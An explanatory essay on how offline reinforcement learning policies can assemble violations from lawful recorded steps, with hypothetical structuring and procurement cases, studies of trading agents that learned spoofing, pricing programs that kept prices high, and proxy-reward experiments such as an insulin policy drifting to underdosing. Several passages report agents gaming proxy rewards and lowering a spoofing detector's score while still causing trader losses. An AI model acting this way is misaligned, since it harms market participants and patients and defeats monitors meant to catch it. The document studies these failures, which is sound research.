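PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the US Treasury was considering raising the reporting threshold. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest Border* (2026) still gives $10,000 as the standard figure, but describes an order requiring certain businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The same series of deposits can therefore be an attempt to evade a report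 in one place but have no bearing on reporting in another.

Stitching could combine innocent deposits into structuring. Suppose a chain of shops trains software to decide how much cash each shop banks each day, and deducts a point for every deposit that triggers a report. Most managers with $27,000 in the safe banked all of it, and the bank filed a report. A few banked $9,000 and kept the rest to pay a supplier the next morning. Other managers started with $18,000, banked $9,000 and used the rest for wages. Many started with $9,000 and banked it all. If the state records only the amount in the safe, the value update can join these three deposits of $9,000. The software then banks $27,000 over three days without triggering a report, although no manager ever split a sum this way.

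The sequence is a crime because of its purpose. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. An examiner should not assume that this is structuring, and should look into the account's history and the nature of the transactions. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring* explains that since a 1994 change in the law, prosecutors no longer have to prove wilfulness, but they must still prove that the defendant acted to evade the report. In the example of the shops, the deduction for each report makes splitting worthwhile. The statute refers to persons, so a court would presumably look for the purpose in whoever chose that reward or knowingly used the result.

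### Methods that seek new combinations

Stitching began as a by-product of the value update, but researchers now design methods specifically to produce it. An early one, from *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn and Montana, 2022), rewrites the data. For each recorded step, it searches the other trajectories for a next state that is at least as likely as the recorded one and has a higher estimated value, then generates an action to reach it. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, this raised the score of plain behaviour cloning from 62 to 95. *DiffStitch* (2024) later used a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to join low-reward trajectories to high-reward ones.

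Baek and colleagues group states instead. Their method learns to estimate how many steps separate any two states, and merges states from different trajectories into one graph node when that estimate is small. A shortest-path algorithm then finds a route through the nodes. They tested the method on a dataset designed to test stitching, in which a simulated four-legged robot moves through a giant maze. The method reduced a million recorded states to 1,966 nodes and scored 88.3, while the best earlier method scored 1.0.

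Like "has left office", each node groups trajectories with different pasts as interchangeable from that point on. In a maze this loses nothing important, since the robot's route to a junction doesn't affect which way it may turn next.

*ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier stitching methods for staying within the support of the behaviour policy. Its own method is designed to pick connection points outside that support, and uses a learned model of the environment to check that the robot can reach them. Across two sets of benchmark tasks, the additional data raised the average score of implicit Q-learning from 36.1 to 45.5, and that of flow Q-learning, a newer algorithm, from 55.5 to 65.7. Implicit Q-learning still scored zero in the giant maze. If an engineer trains a support-constrained policy on data enlarged in this way, the constraint keeps the policy close to behaviour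 that is partly synthetic.

*NEEDLEWORK* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) presents the most recent of these methods, which works on real robots. In its laundry-folding example, one demonstration folds the sleeves well and the bottom badly, and another does the reverse. The method looks for short sequences of actions that would connect the good parts. Its success rate was higher than that of the strongest alternative on each task, by 24 percentage points in folding sweaters and 18 in racking dishes, with 50 trials per policy on each task.

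The method accepts a connection between successful trajectories only if it passes two tests. A trained verifier must predict that the actions will reach their target, and the connection must save steps:

steps saved = (steps left on the old path) − (steps in the connection + steps left on the new path).

Counting steps works for laundry, where an extra grasp only wastes time. In a benefits office, the four-week wait for a missing document and the invitation to reply before a refusal also add steps to settling a claim. A method that searched the office's files for shortcuts would count removing them as an improvement. Neither test checks whether a step was there to protect someone.

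An office might hope to avoid the problem by using a method without the value update, such as the Decision Transformer, which learns to continue recorded sequences towards a given total reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it is weaker at stitching because it imitates sequences that occurred. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) argues that methods of this kind cannot stitch in general, even with infinite data. This limitation would be a useful safeguard for the procurement officials, but researchers treat it as a defect to repair. *DaCe-DT* (2026) lists the inability to stitch among the problems of existing methods, and *QHyer* (2026) argues that such models need guidance from value estimates to find good places to join trajectories.

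The safeguard may also be less effective than it seems. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that use the value update with Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the total reward of complete runs. In a grid world, a program had to carry three boxes to their targets. During training, one box was always in place at the start, so the program moved only two. When it had to move all three, most methods of both kinds did nearly as well as in training, and larger networks reduced the remaining gap. The test required only states that the program had already seen.

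In a harder test, the program learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The method with the value update succeeded almost every time with one box and never with four. With more boxes, it often produced arrangements that had not occurred in training. The programs in both tests gathered their own data, so the results are only tentative evidence about offline learning. They suggest that stitching is unreliable in complicated settings but can occur without the value update.

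### Would a complete state prevent the violation?

The strongest objection to the contract example is that the support constraint works properly and the state is badly defined. Whether officials may join the firm depends on whether they awarded it a contract, and "has left office" omits this. If the state included an official's full history, those who had awarded the contract would be in a different state from those who had not. All of those who had awarded it retired, so joining the firm would have zero probability in their state, and a support constraint would forbid it.

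The objection is correct about this example. In principle, it also applies to every violation that depends on earlier events in the records, because a sequence that nobody followed must include an action that departs from every recorded history, and that action is unsupported.

However, "has left office" is a complete state by the usual technical standard, which requires only that the state and the action determine the probability of every reward and next state. The job at the firm gives 8 points whatever the official did earlier, so adding the history would not improve any prediction, and an engineer who tested the state by its predictive accuracy would find nothing missing.

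Full histories also make learning very hard, because they almost never repeat. If each step can produce one of three observations, thirteen steps can produce about 1.6 million different histories, so a million records could not cover them all. Hong and colleagues derive a bound on how far a standard offline method may fall short of the best policy, which grows with the number of possible histories and so exponentially with the number of steps. They argue that no offline algorithm can avoid this shortfall unless it can generalise to histories it has not seen.

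In the office, nearly every file would then have a unique history. Where a history occurs only once, the policy can only repeat what that one official did. For a new claimant whose history matches no file, the records contain no supported action. Using full histories would therefore prevent new violations, but only because the policy could learn almost nothing from the records.

In practice, learning from histories depends on neural networks generalising between similar ones. But a network that treats two histories as alike has merged them again, and its training determines which differences it ignores. Robot experiments suggest that this often goes badly when the network receives the full history. *BPP* (2026) found that robot policies given their full history relied on accidental correlations, because the demonstrations covered too few of the possible histories. In *Workspace Models* (2026),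 a program was shown its goal once and had to retain it until the end of the task. Its success rate fell as the task grew longer, and appeared to level off even with more demonstrations. These imitation tasks had no support constraint, but the shortage of matching histories is the same.

The usual remedy is to compress the history. *BPP* keeps a few key frames that matter for the task. *AMBER* (2026), which covers programs that operate websites, describes retaining every past observation as prohibitively expensive and replaces the history with a short context containing what the program needs to complete its task. Because both methods select information for the task, they can leave out a fact that matters only for complying with a norm.

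Hong and colleagues give a precise criterion for compression, known as a bisimulation metric. The distance between two histories τ and τ′ is

d(τ, τ′) = |r(τ) − r(τ′)| + W₁(P(·|τ), P(·|τ′)),

where r is the expected reward under a given policy, P is the distribution of what comes next, and W₁ measures how far apart two distributions are. Histories at a small distance can share one summary. Hong and colleagues prove that this greatly reduces the amount of data the program needs. In simple navigation and language tasks, training a program to respect these distances helped where standard methods had failed. Where standard methods already worked, they turned out to be reducing the same error without any instruction to do so.

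Suppose two officials have just left office, only one of them awarded the contract, and the policy has both join the firm. Both get a reward of 8 and both careers end, so d = |8 − 8| + 0 = 0. The criterion therefore merges the two histories and discards who awarded the contract, which is the fact the law depends on. The histories would stay separate if the reward included a fine for the unlawful move, but nobody in the records made that move, so the records contain no fine. A program that has to estimate the distances from data might happen to keep the histories separate, but only because it has no data on officials who joined the firm after awarding the contract.

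In the contract example, the company could make a much smaller change by adding one yes-or-no field to the state, showing whether the official had awarded the firm a contract in the past two years. This would at most double the number of states, and it would be enough to put the unlawful move outside the support. But the company has to know the law to choose that field, and the protection fails once the records contain an offender. The change also excludes harmless moves. For example, all 100 officials who awarded the contract retired, so the policy could not advise any of their successors to take a job at a university.

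No single data field would be enough to detect structuring. The deposits may be spread over several banks, so that no bank has a record of them all, and even a complete list would not include the customer's reason for dividing the money.

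## Have learning systems built violations out of permitted actions?

The procurement officials and the chain of shops are invented, so they show only that a policy could build a violation out of lawful steps. Trading programs have done so in experiments. In the clearest experiment, Byrd (2022, *Learning Not to Spoof*) gave a program a few ordinary trading actions and a reward for profit, and the program combined the actions into spoofing, a form of market manipulation.

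US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order goes through. A typical spoofer buys some shares, then places large bids just below the best current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells at the higher price and cancels the large bids before anyone fills them. According to Byrd, the US futures regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one that settled for a record $920 million.

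Each step is lawful in itself, and traders cancel orders for good reasons every day. Byrd illustrates the difference with the same eight actions in two different orders:

| | Sequence of actions |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | buy, bid, bid, bid, sell, cancel, cancel, cancel |
| Not spoofing | bid, cancel, sell, bid, bid, buy, cancel, cancel |

In the first sequence, three bids are standing when the trader sells, so they can raise the sale price. In the second, no bids are standing when the trader sells. Two are standing when the trader buys, but they can only raise the purchase price.

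### Byrd's simulated market

The market had 1,010 background traders. Five hundred placed bids and offers at random around a private valuation, and 500 compared the market price with their own estimate of the share's value. The other ten were fast traders who predicted short-term price movements from the order book, the list of unfilled bids and offers. Spoofing mainly deceives traders like these.

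Byrd first added a hand-written spoofing program and recorded everything the traders did. He cut the records into sequences of twenty actions and labelled the ones from the spoofing program, about 85,000 out of 2.6 million. He then trained a neural network to recognise the spoofing sequences using only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. This detector scores each sequence from 0 to 1. On test data, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence.

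Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with learning agents. They used Q-learning, and their reward was the gain or loss on each sale minus a small fee for every request to the exchange. The state was a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent owned shares or had unfilled orders. A restricted agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. An unrestricted agent could also place a bid slightly below the market price, cancel its open orders, or renew a bid after the market had moved. Byrd trained each agent for ten simulated days and measured its results over the next ten.

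Two further agents had all six actions but received guidance from the detector. For one of them, Byrd multiplied the profit from a sale by one minus the detector's score, so a profit of $1,000 at a score of 0.9 counted as only $100. For the other, he changed how the agent chose its actions. The program added each possible next action to the agent's recent history, computed the resulting score Θ, and chose the action with a probability proportional to

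exp(Q · (1 − Θ)).

As written, this formula discourages suspicious actions only when their estimated value Q is positive. It moves a negative Q closer to zero, which makes the action more likely.

| Agent | Average detector score | Average daily profit ($) | Average daily result of an order-book trader ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
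| Restricted agent | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unrestricted agent | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Guided through its choice of action | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Guided through its reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

(The last column leaves out the fastest order-book trader, whom Byrd reports separately.)

Nobody told the unrestricted agent to spoof, but its actions closely resembled spoofing and earned about 150 times as much as the restricted agent's. The exact multiple means little because the $61,764 figure is for bids of 2,500 shares, and at other sizes the agent earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day. The 0.755 score is an average over all sizes.

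A support constraint would probably not have prevented the spoofing. If the records of honest traders contained all six actions in every state, every step the unrestricted agent took would have been within the support. Removing the agent's ability to place and cancel waiting bids did prevent spoofing, but honest traders normally place and cancel such bids too.

### What the detector can establish

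Byrd treats a high detector score as spoofing, but the score measures only how much a sequence resembles the output of one hand-written program in its various settings. It cannot measure intent, on which the legal definition of spoofing depends. Byrd notes that the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading, so a firm whose program spoofs by accident may not be breaking the rule.

The other traders' losses are separate evidence that the unrestricted agent was manipulating the market. Order-book traders lost on average over 400 times as much alongside it as alongside the restricted agent, as one would expect if false bids were misleading them.

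Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof, but the same evidence raises doubts about this. Order-book traders still lost about $84,000 a day beside them, nearly 50 times their losses beside the restricted agent. The guided agents may have placed and cancelled bids in lawful but confusing ways, or they may have found a form of manipulation absent from the detector's training data. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes". The agents' training also favoured low detector scores, so a low score is weak evidence of honest conduct. An average of 0.043 could also come from scores near 1 in about one sequence out of 23 and near 0 in the rest.

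### Other models of market manipulation

An earlier model treated spoofing as a single ready-made action. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, represented a trader's holdings as squares on a small grid, with one square blocked because too few people were trading. An honest trader had to go around the blocked square, while a spoofer could move the block. From one square, reaching the goal took two steps with spoofing and four without.

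When spoofing cost no more than honest trading, it was among the best actions in most states. When the researchers added fines that raised its cost to as much as 4.53 per action, against 1 for an ordinary move, only honest actions remained optimal. When they instead made spoofing less likely to work, it was still among the best actions in several states, even with a one-in-ten chance of success. The researchers chose a grid on which manipulation could be profitable and supplied the manipulative actions. Their model therefore helps to explain when a known violation is worth committing, but not how a program could assemble a new one.

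*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes a program that could only choose how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps. In the simulated market, large trades moved the price only slightly more than small ones did, so a trader could push the price up with a series of purchases, then sell everything at once near the top. The program did this after 500 practice runs. Its profits were statistically significant at all but the highest of the three levels of price volatility tested.

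It is less clear how much of this strategy the program discovered on its own. The researchers required it to end with no shares, and their reward formula favoured buying at every step. When they reversed the sign in the formula, the program sold first instead. They also define "price manipulation" as any round trip expected to profit purely from its own effect on the price, and a court might not consider every such trade illegal.

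### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Pricing programs can also produce a harmful pattern from choices that are lawful one at a time. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market. In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the period before. They could not communicate. The researchers measured the outcome as

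Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms act as a monopoly. Once the programs had settled down, Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to lower its price for a single period. The other lowered its price too, and both then returned gradually to the old level. The researchers interpreted this as a learned punishment that made undercutting unprofitable. In support of this, Δ fell to 0.16 when they set the programs to weight future profits much less, so that later punishment mattered less.

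Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices again settled well above the competitive level, on average about two thirds of the way to the monopoly price. A one-period price cut was again unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But the researchers found three reasons to doubt that the programs were punishing each other:

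- When they forced one program to raise its price, the other responded with a price cut in 960 pairs, much as it did to undercutting.
- In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point, so they would have done so after any disturbance.
- The best possible plan against the other program would have raised a program's profits by 17.5 per cent on average.

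According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, prices stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they had found the plans that would have been profitable. Most of their pairs trained for a fixed time. In five pairs that trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the available gain was smaller, at 10.4 per cent. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper, derives conditions under which Q-learning firms remain at high prices once they stop experimenting.

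The evidence from real markets is less direct. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Firms could use other methods, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that newer algorithms learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning in some runs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) cautions that firms may adopt better pricing models at the same time as learning programs, which makes it hard to attribute a price rise to collusion.

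### Is it a violation at all?

Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion. Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a system of rewards and punishments keeps them up. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the term to any price above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices can arise without threats, because a firm that deploys an algorithm commits itself to that algorithm's behaviour.

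Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements and is fairly lenient towards tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Two firms whose programs independently learn to charge high prices may therefore break no law, even though their customers pay more than they would under competition.

Recent legal action in the United States has concentrated on competitors who share pricing software. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of their nonpublic data. The proposed settlement requires nonpublic training data to be at least 12 months old and includes no fine or finding of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). In July 2026, Mealey's reported a consent judgment covering LivCor, a landlord in the same case (*Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor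 In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). Such settlements leave the main legal question open, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap (*The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2026).

California has amended its competition law to forbid using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends, according to LexBlog (2026). But a California court rejected, without a full trial, a price-fixing claim against Yardi, another maker of rental software, and its clients (Cross, *New Ruling Clarifies Algorithmic Price-Fixing Antitrust Risk*). None of these cases settles whether programs that learn separately, without sharing data or software, can break the law.

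### Would the same thing happen with fixed records?

Byrd's agents and the pricing programs learned by trial and error in simulations, not from fixed records. When pricing researchers use the term "offline learning", they usually mean training a program in a simulation before a firm uses it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) explains that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market.

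No published study seems to have trained an offline policy on logged orders or prices and then tested whether it manipulated the market. A few studies come close. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books* (2019), Wei, Wang and colleagues built a model of a stock market from historical data alone and trained a trading program inside it. The program remained profitable on the real market, but they emphasise its profit, not whether its conduct was lawful.

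Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, replayed five days of Nasdaq orders for nine securities through a simulated exchange. A trading agent could buy, sell and choose the mood of social media posts, which a language model wrote. A second trader acted on the mood of the posts it read. Being able to post raised the agent's average profit by about 50 per cent, although it was not instructed to mislead anyone. Results varied widely from day to day, and the agent's profit rose for only seven of the nine securities. The agent learned by trial and error. Byrd added the posts to the simulation, so a support constraint based on the Nasdaq records would have excluded them.

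Some of the conditions that make spoofing possible would also hold when a system learns from fixed records. Honest traders place bids while they own shares, sell when the price rises, and cancel bids they no longer want. If the state leaves out a trader's order history, the value update can stitch these steps into a spoofing sequence. Stitching may not even be necessary, because a trader who bids for more shares, sees the price jump, changes her mind and sells will innocently produce Byrd's spoofing sequence. If the sequence is profitable, a learned policy could repeat it every day.

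It is less certain that the policy would find spoofing profitable, because spoofing works only if other traders react, and in a simple replay of old orders they cannot react to the new program's bids. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) found that most studies of its kind used historical data, which does not fully capture a program's own effect on prices. In the records, prices may still tend to rise after large bids. But good news about a company can cause both the bids and the rise, so a policy might overestimate how much a false bid would raise prices.

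Public market data are also anonymous, so nobody can link a bid to the same trader's later sale. Ragel and Challet (2024), in *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data*, partly work around these problems. After each of their program's actions, they jump to a point in the records where the market was in a similar state and a similar action had just occurred, and continue from there. The program earned considerably more this way than with a plain replay. Because the method includes the market's recorded reactions, it might also make manipulation easier to learn, though their aim was to improve ordinary trading. A brokerage whose records identify its own clients would avoid the anonymity problem.

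High prices could carry over more directly. Suppose two firms kept their prices high for years and neither ever made a large cut. A large cut is then outside the support, so a policy constrained to their records is not allowed to make one, even if it would be profitable. The constraint would preserve the high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso give much the same explanation for their programs, which never learned what a better plan would earn.

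Mistakes in estimating demand can also raise prices. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work on firms that ignore their competitors when they estimate demand from past sales. Such firms can underestimate how much customers care about price, and so charge too much. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which firms that fit a faulty demand model, then choose the best price according to it, charge more than the competitive price even without threats or an agreement.

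Two programs that have learned to coordinate with each other would probably stop if either faced a new competitor. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired separately trained programs and prevented further learning, prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. In the original study, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2 after a similar change, then recovered much of the loss as the programs kept learning. A policy trained only on old records could not adapt in this way because it does not keep learning.

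## When does a familiar action become harmful because the situation has changed?

A policy can also do harm with an action that was common, lawful and harmless when people took it. Suppose officials at the benefits office asked for a birth certificate in 30 per cent of files of a certain kind. The registry issued certificates within a week, so destitute claimants still had money within the ten days that the law allows. The same request could later break that rule for any of these reasons:

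- The policy itself leads to different states. It asks for certificates a little more often than the officials did, and unfinished files pile up. After some months a claim waits a week before anyone opens it, and the certificate takes a second week.
- The world changes after the records end. The registry closes half its counters, and a certificate now takes a month.
- Many copies of the policy act at once. Every benefits office in the country installs the software, and the registry receives more requests than it can handle.

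The request is within the support of historical behaviour in every case, but staying close to that behaviour helps more in some cases than in others. If the policy matched the officials' probabilities exactly and nothing else changed, the backlog would not build up. Exact matching would not help once the registry had closed its counters. With many offices using the software, it would help only if each copy of the software varied its choices as the officials had.

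### How a small bias leads to new states

The *occupancy measure* describes where a policy spends its time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ].

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all steps, E_π averages over runs of the policy, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. When γ is close to 1, μ_π(s, a) is roughly the fraction of steps at which the policy is in state s and takes action a. The occupancy measure depends on how often the policy reaches a state, as well as on the action probabilities that a per-step constraint compares.

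Take a depot that holds 300 crates of emergency medicine, and suppose the law requires the stock to stay above 200. (The depot is invented.) Each day the manager either buys a crate or releases one. Past managers did each half the time, whatever the level. Releasing crates saves storage costs, which the reward measures. A support constraint would let the policy release a crate every day, and the stock would reach the limit after 100 days. Suppose instead that a tight density constraint holds the policy to releasing a crate on 55 per cent of days. Its KL divergence from past behaviour is then

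0.55 · ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.5) ≈ 0.005 nats per day.

On average the policy loses a tenth of a crate a day, so after 1,000 days the expected stock is 100 crates lower, exactly at the limit.

| Days | Expected fall under the policy | Chance that past managers' stock fell at least that far | Chance under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 crates | 18% | 54% |
| 400 | 40 crates | 2.6% | 52% |
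| 1,000 | 100 crates | 0.09% | 51% |

The expected fall grows in proportion to the number of days, while random variation grows only with their square root. A 100-day trial would probably reveal nothing, because a fall of ten crates was quite ordinary under the managers. By day 1,000, the policy has raised the chance of a breach from about one in a thousand to one in two.

The state here already includes the stock level, so adding missing history does not help, though it would have stopped the procurement officials' unlawful career. The records also contain little about low stocks. Among 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 days each, about one would have ended with 200 crates or fewer.

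Real managers would probably buy more when the stock ran low. Suppose their probability of releasing a crate fell by one percentage point for every ten crates below 300. If a policy released crates five points more often than the managers did at every stock level, the stock would fall only to about 250 crates, where the managers' five-point reduction would offset the policy's five-point excess. The stock would rarely reach 200. The harm from a small bias therefore depends on whether the system, or the recorded behaviour, counteracts the drift.

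### Compounding error in imitation learning

Researchers first met this problem in imitation learning, where a program copies an expert and receives no reward. They call it *compounding error*, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to Pomerleau's 1988 work, at the start of the field. A program that copies a driver might steer slightly wrong and end up closer to the kerb than the driver ever was. It has no example to copy there, so its next error is likely to be larger.

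*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the calculation for a program that never recovers from an error. If the program errs with probability ε at each step of an H-step run, it makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. For small ε, the expected loss is roughly εH²/2. With an error probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, the program loses about 48 steps on average in a run of 1,000. If it recovered from each error immediately, it would lose an average of 0.1 steps. Doubling the run to 2,000 steps raises the average loss without recovery to about 187 steps, nearly four times as many.

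According to *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data* (2022), errors add up in behaviour cloning because it does not directly minimise the difference between the states the learner visits and those the expert visited. The best-known remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the program act and then asks the expert what to do in the states the program reached. A program that learns only from old records cannot use this remedy because it has no expert to consult.

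The quadratic loss is a worst case, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that behaviour cloning often works well in practice. It also found that the standard benchmarks were too easy to show the problem, so good scores on them are weak evidence of good performance in harder settings.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, with a standard training loss, the copy's shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the run, rather than quadratically as older theory suggested, if the expert always does the same thing in the same state and one rule covers all time steps. In a simulated walking task, longer runs did not make the copy worse relative to the total reward available. The analysis assumes that the program can represent the expert's policy exactly. When the expert's choices vary at random, as they do in a behaviour policy that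 mixes thirty disagreeing officers, the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Imitation errors can be much worse when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a dose. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when a smooth, deterministic policy copies a smooth, deterministic expert, its errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. This happens because the demonstrations may fit two different systems, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. The result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning, because it depends on the form of the learned policy, not on the training method. The problem eases if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. In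 experiments, policies that commit to several actions at a time also did better.

All this work measures how much reward a copy loses through accidental errors. A policy trained for reward deviates towards whatever earns more of it, which makes drift more likely. If the depot's policy leaned five percentage points towards buying or releasing at random each day, the expected stock would stay at 300. The stock falls because releasing crates earns reward every day, so the policy leans towards releasing every day.

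### A slightly lower dose of insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether constraining occupancy can prevent such drift. One experiment simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator based on one the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The base policy imitated a standard insulin controller. The true reward measured the patient's health risk, but the program trained on a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin.

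One learned policy stayed close to the base policy's doses but was more likely to give slightly less insulin, because insulin costs money. Over time, the patient's typical glucose level moved far outside the healthy range, though no single dose needed to be unusual for this to happen.

The researchers compared two kinds of penalty. An *action constraint* penalises differences between the learned policy's and the base policy's choices in each state, as a density constraint does. An *occupancy constraint* penalises differences between the two policies' occupancy measures. To estimate these differences, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the states and actions of one policy from those of the other. They repeated the comparison in several other simulations.

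| | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no constraint | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Action constraint (KL) | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Action constraint (χ²) | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy constraint (χ²) | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

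The figures are true rewards, so higher is better. Each is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength. In the glucose simulation, the action constraints prevented disaster but did not improve on the base policy. The occupancy constraint achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward.

Action constraints did help in the traffic simulation, where a few self-driving cars merged onto a motorway among human drivers. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward depended on commuting time. With no constraint, a self-driving car stopped permanently on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving fast while everyone behind the car waited. Both action constraints prevented this and clearly beat the base policy. They probably worked better here than in the insulin case because the insulin exploit used only ordinary doses. Human drivers hardly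 ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so every moment the car stands still adds to the action penalty.

The occupancy constraint performed less well in the pandemic simulation, where the policy set lockdown rules and the proxy left out some political downsides. It achieved about 11 per cent of the available gain, or somewhat more in a version that compared only states.

The results also depend heavily on penalty strength. The researchers picked the best strength by looking at the true reward, which a real office or hospital could not do. Of the seven strengths they tried for the χ² occupancy constraint on glucose, only three beat the base policy. The strongest penalty scored −113.3, much worse than keeping the base policy.

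### What the occupancy bound guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues support the constraint with a theorem. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, a number above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over the states and actions the learned policy visits. It penalises visits to states that are rare under the base policy more heavily than the KL divergence does. A state and action that the learned policy visits 100 times as often as the base policy counts as 99 in the average for χ², but only ln 100, or about 4.6, for KL.

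Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by half a standard deviation. If χ² is 0.36, the true reward must rise by at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.175 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward may fall.

An occupancy penalty can register a much larger difference between the policy and the managers than a penalty on daily choices. At the depot, the χ² divergence between the policy's daily choices and the managers' is 0.01, while the divergence between their distributions of stock levels on day 1,000 is about 21,000.

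The theorem applies only if the learned policy never takes an action in a state where the base policy never took that action. It therefore assumes a support constraint on state-action pairs and adds a penalty to that constraint. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. Calculating the bound also requires r, which depends on the unknown true reward.

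For norms, the comparison with the base policy matters most. If past officials broke a rule in 2 per cent of cases, a policy that matches their true reward may break it just as often. Because the true reward is a single total, a policy could also break the rule more often than they did and still score higher, if its other results improved enough.

No such bound exists for action constraints. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for almost any way of measuring and weighting the difference between action probabilities, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalised proxy score but lowers the true reward. In their construction, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving from one state to another that it can never leave. The proxy rewards this move, but the true reward penalises it. The learned policy doubles the chance, for instance from 1 to 2 per cent a step. The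 KL divergence in the first state is only about 0.004 nats, but the second state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two thirds.

This proves that action constraints cannot give a general guarantee. It does not show that they usually fail, and they worked in the traffic simulation. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, the two kinds of constraint are equivalent because the answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

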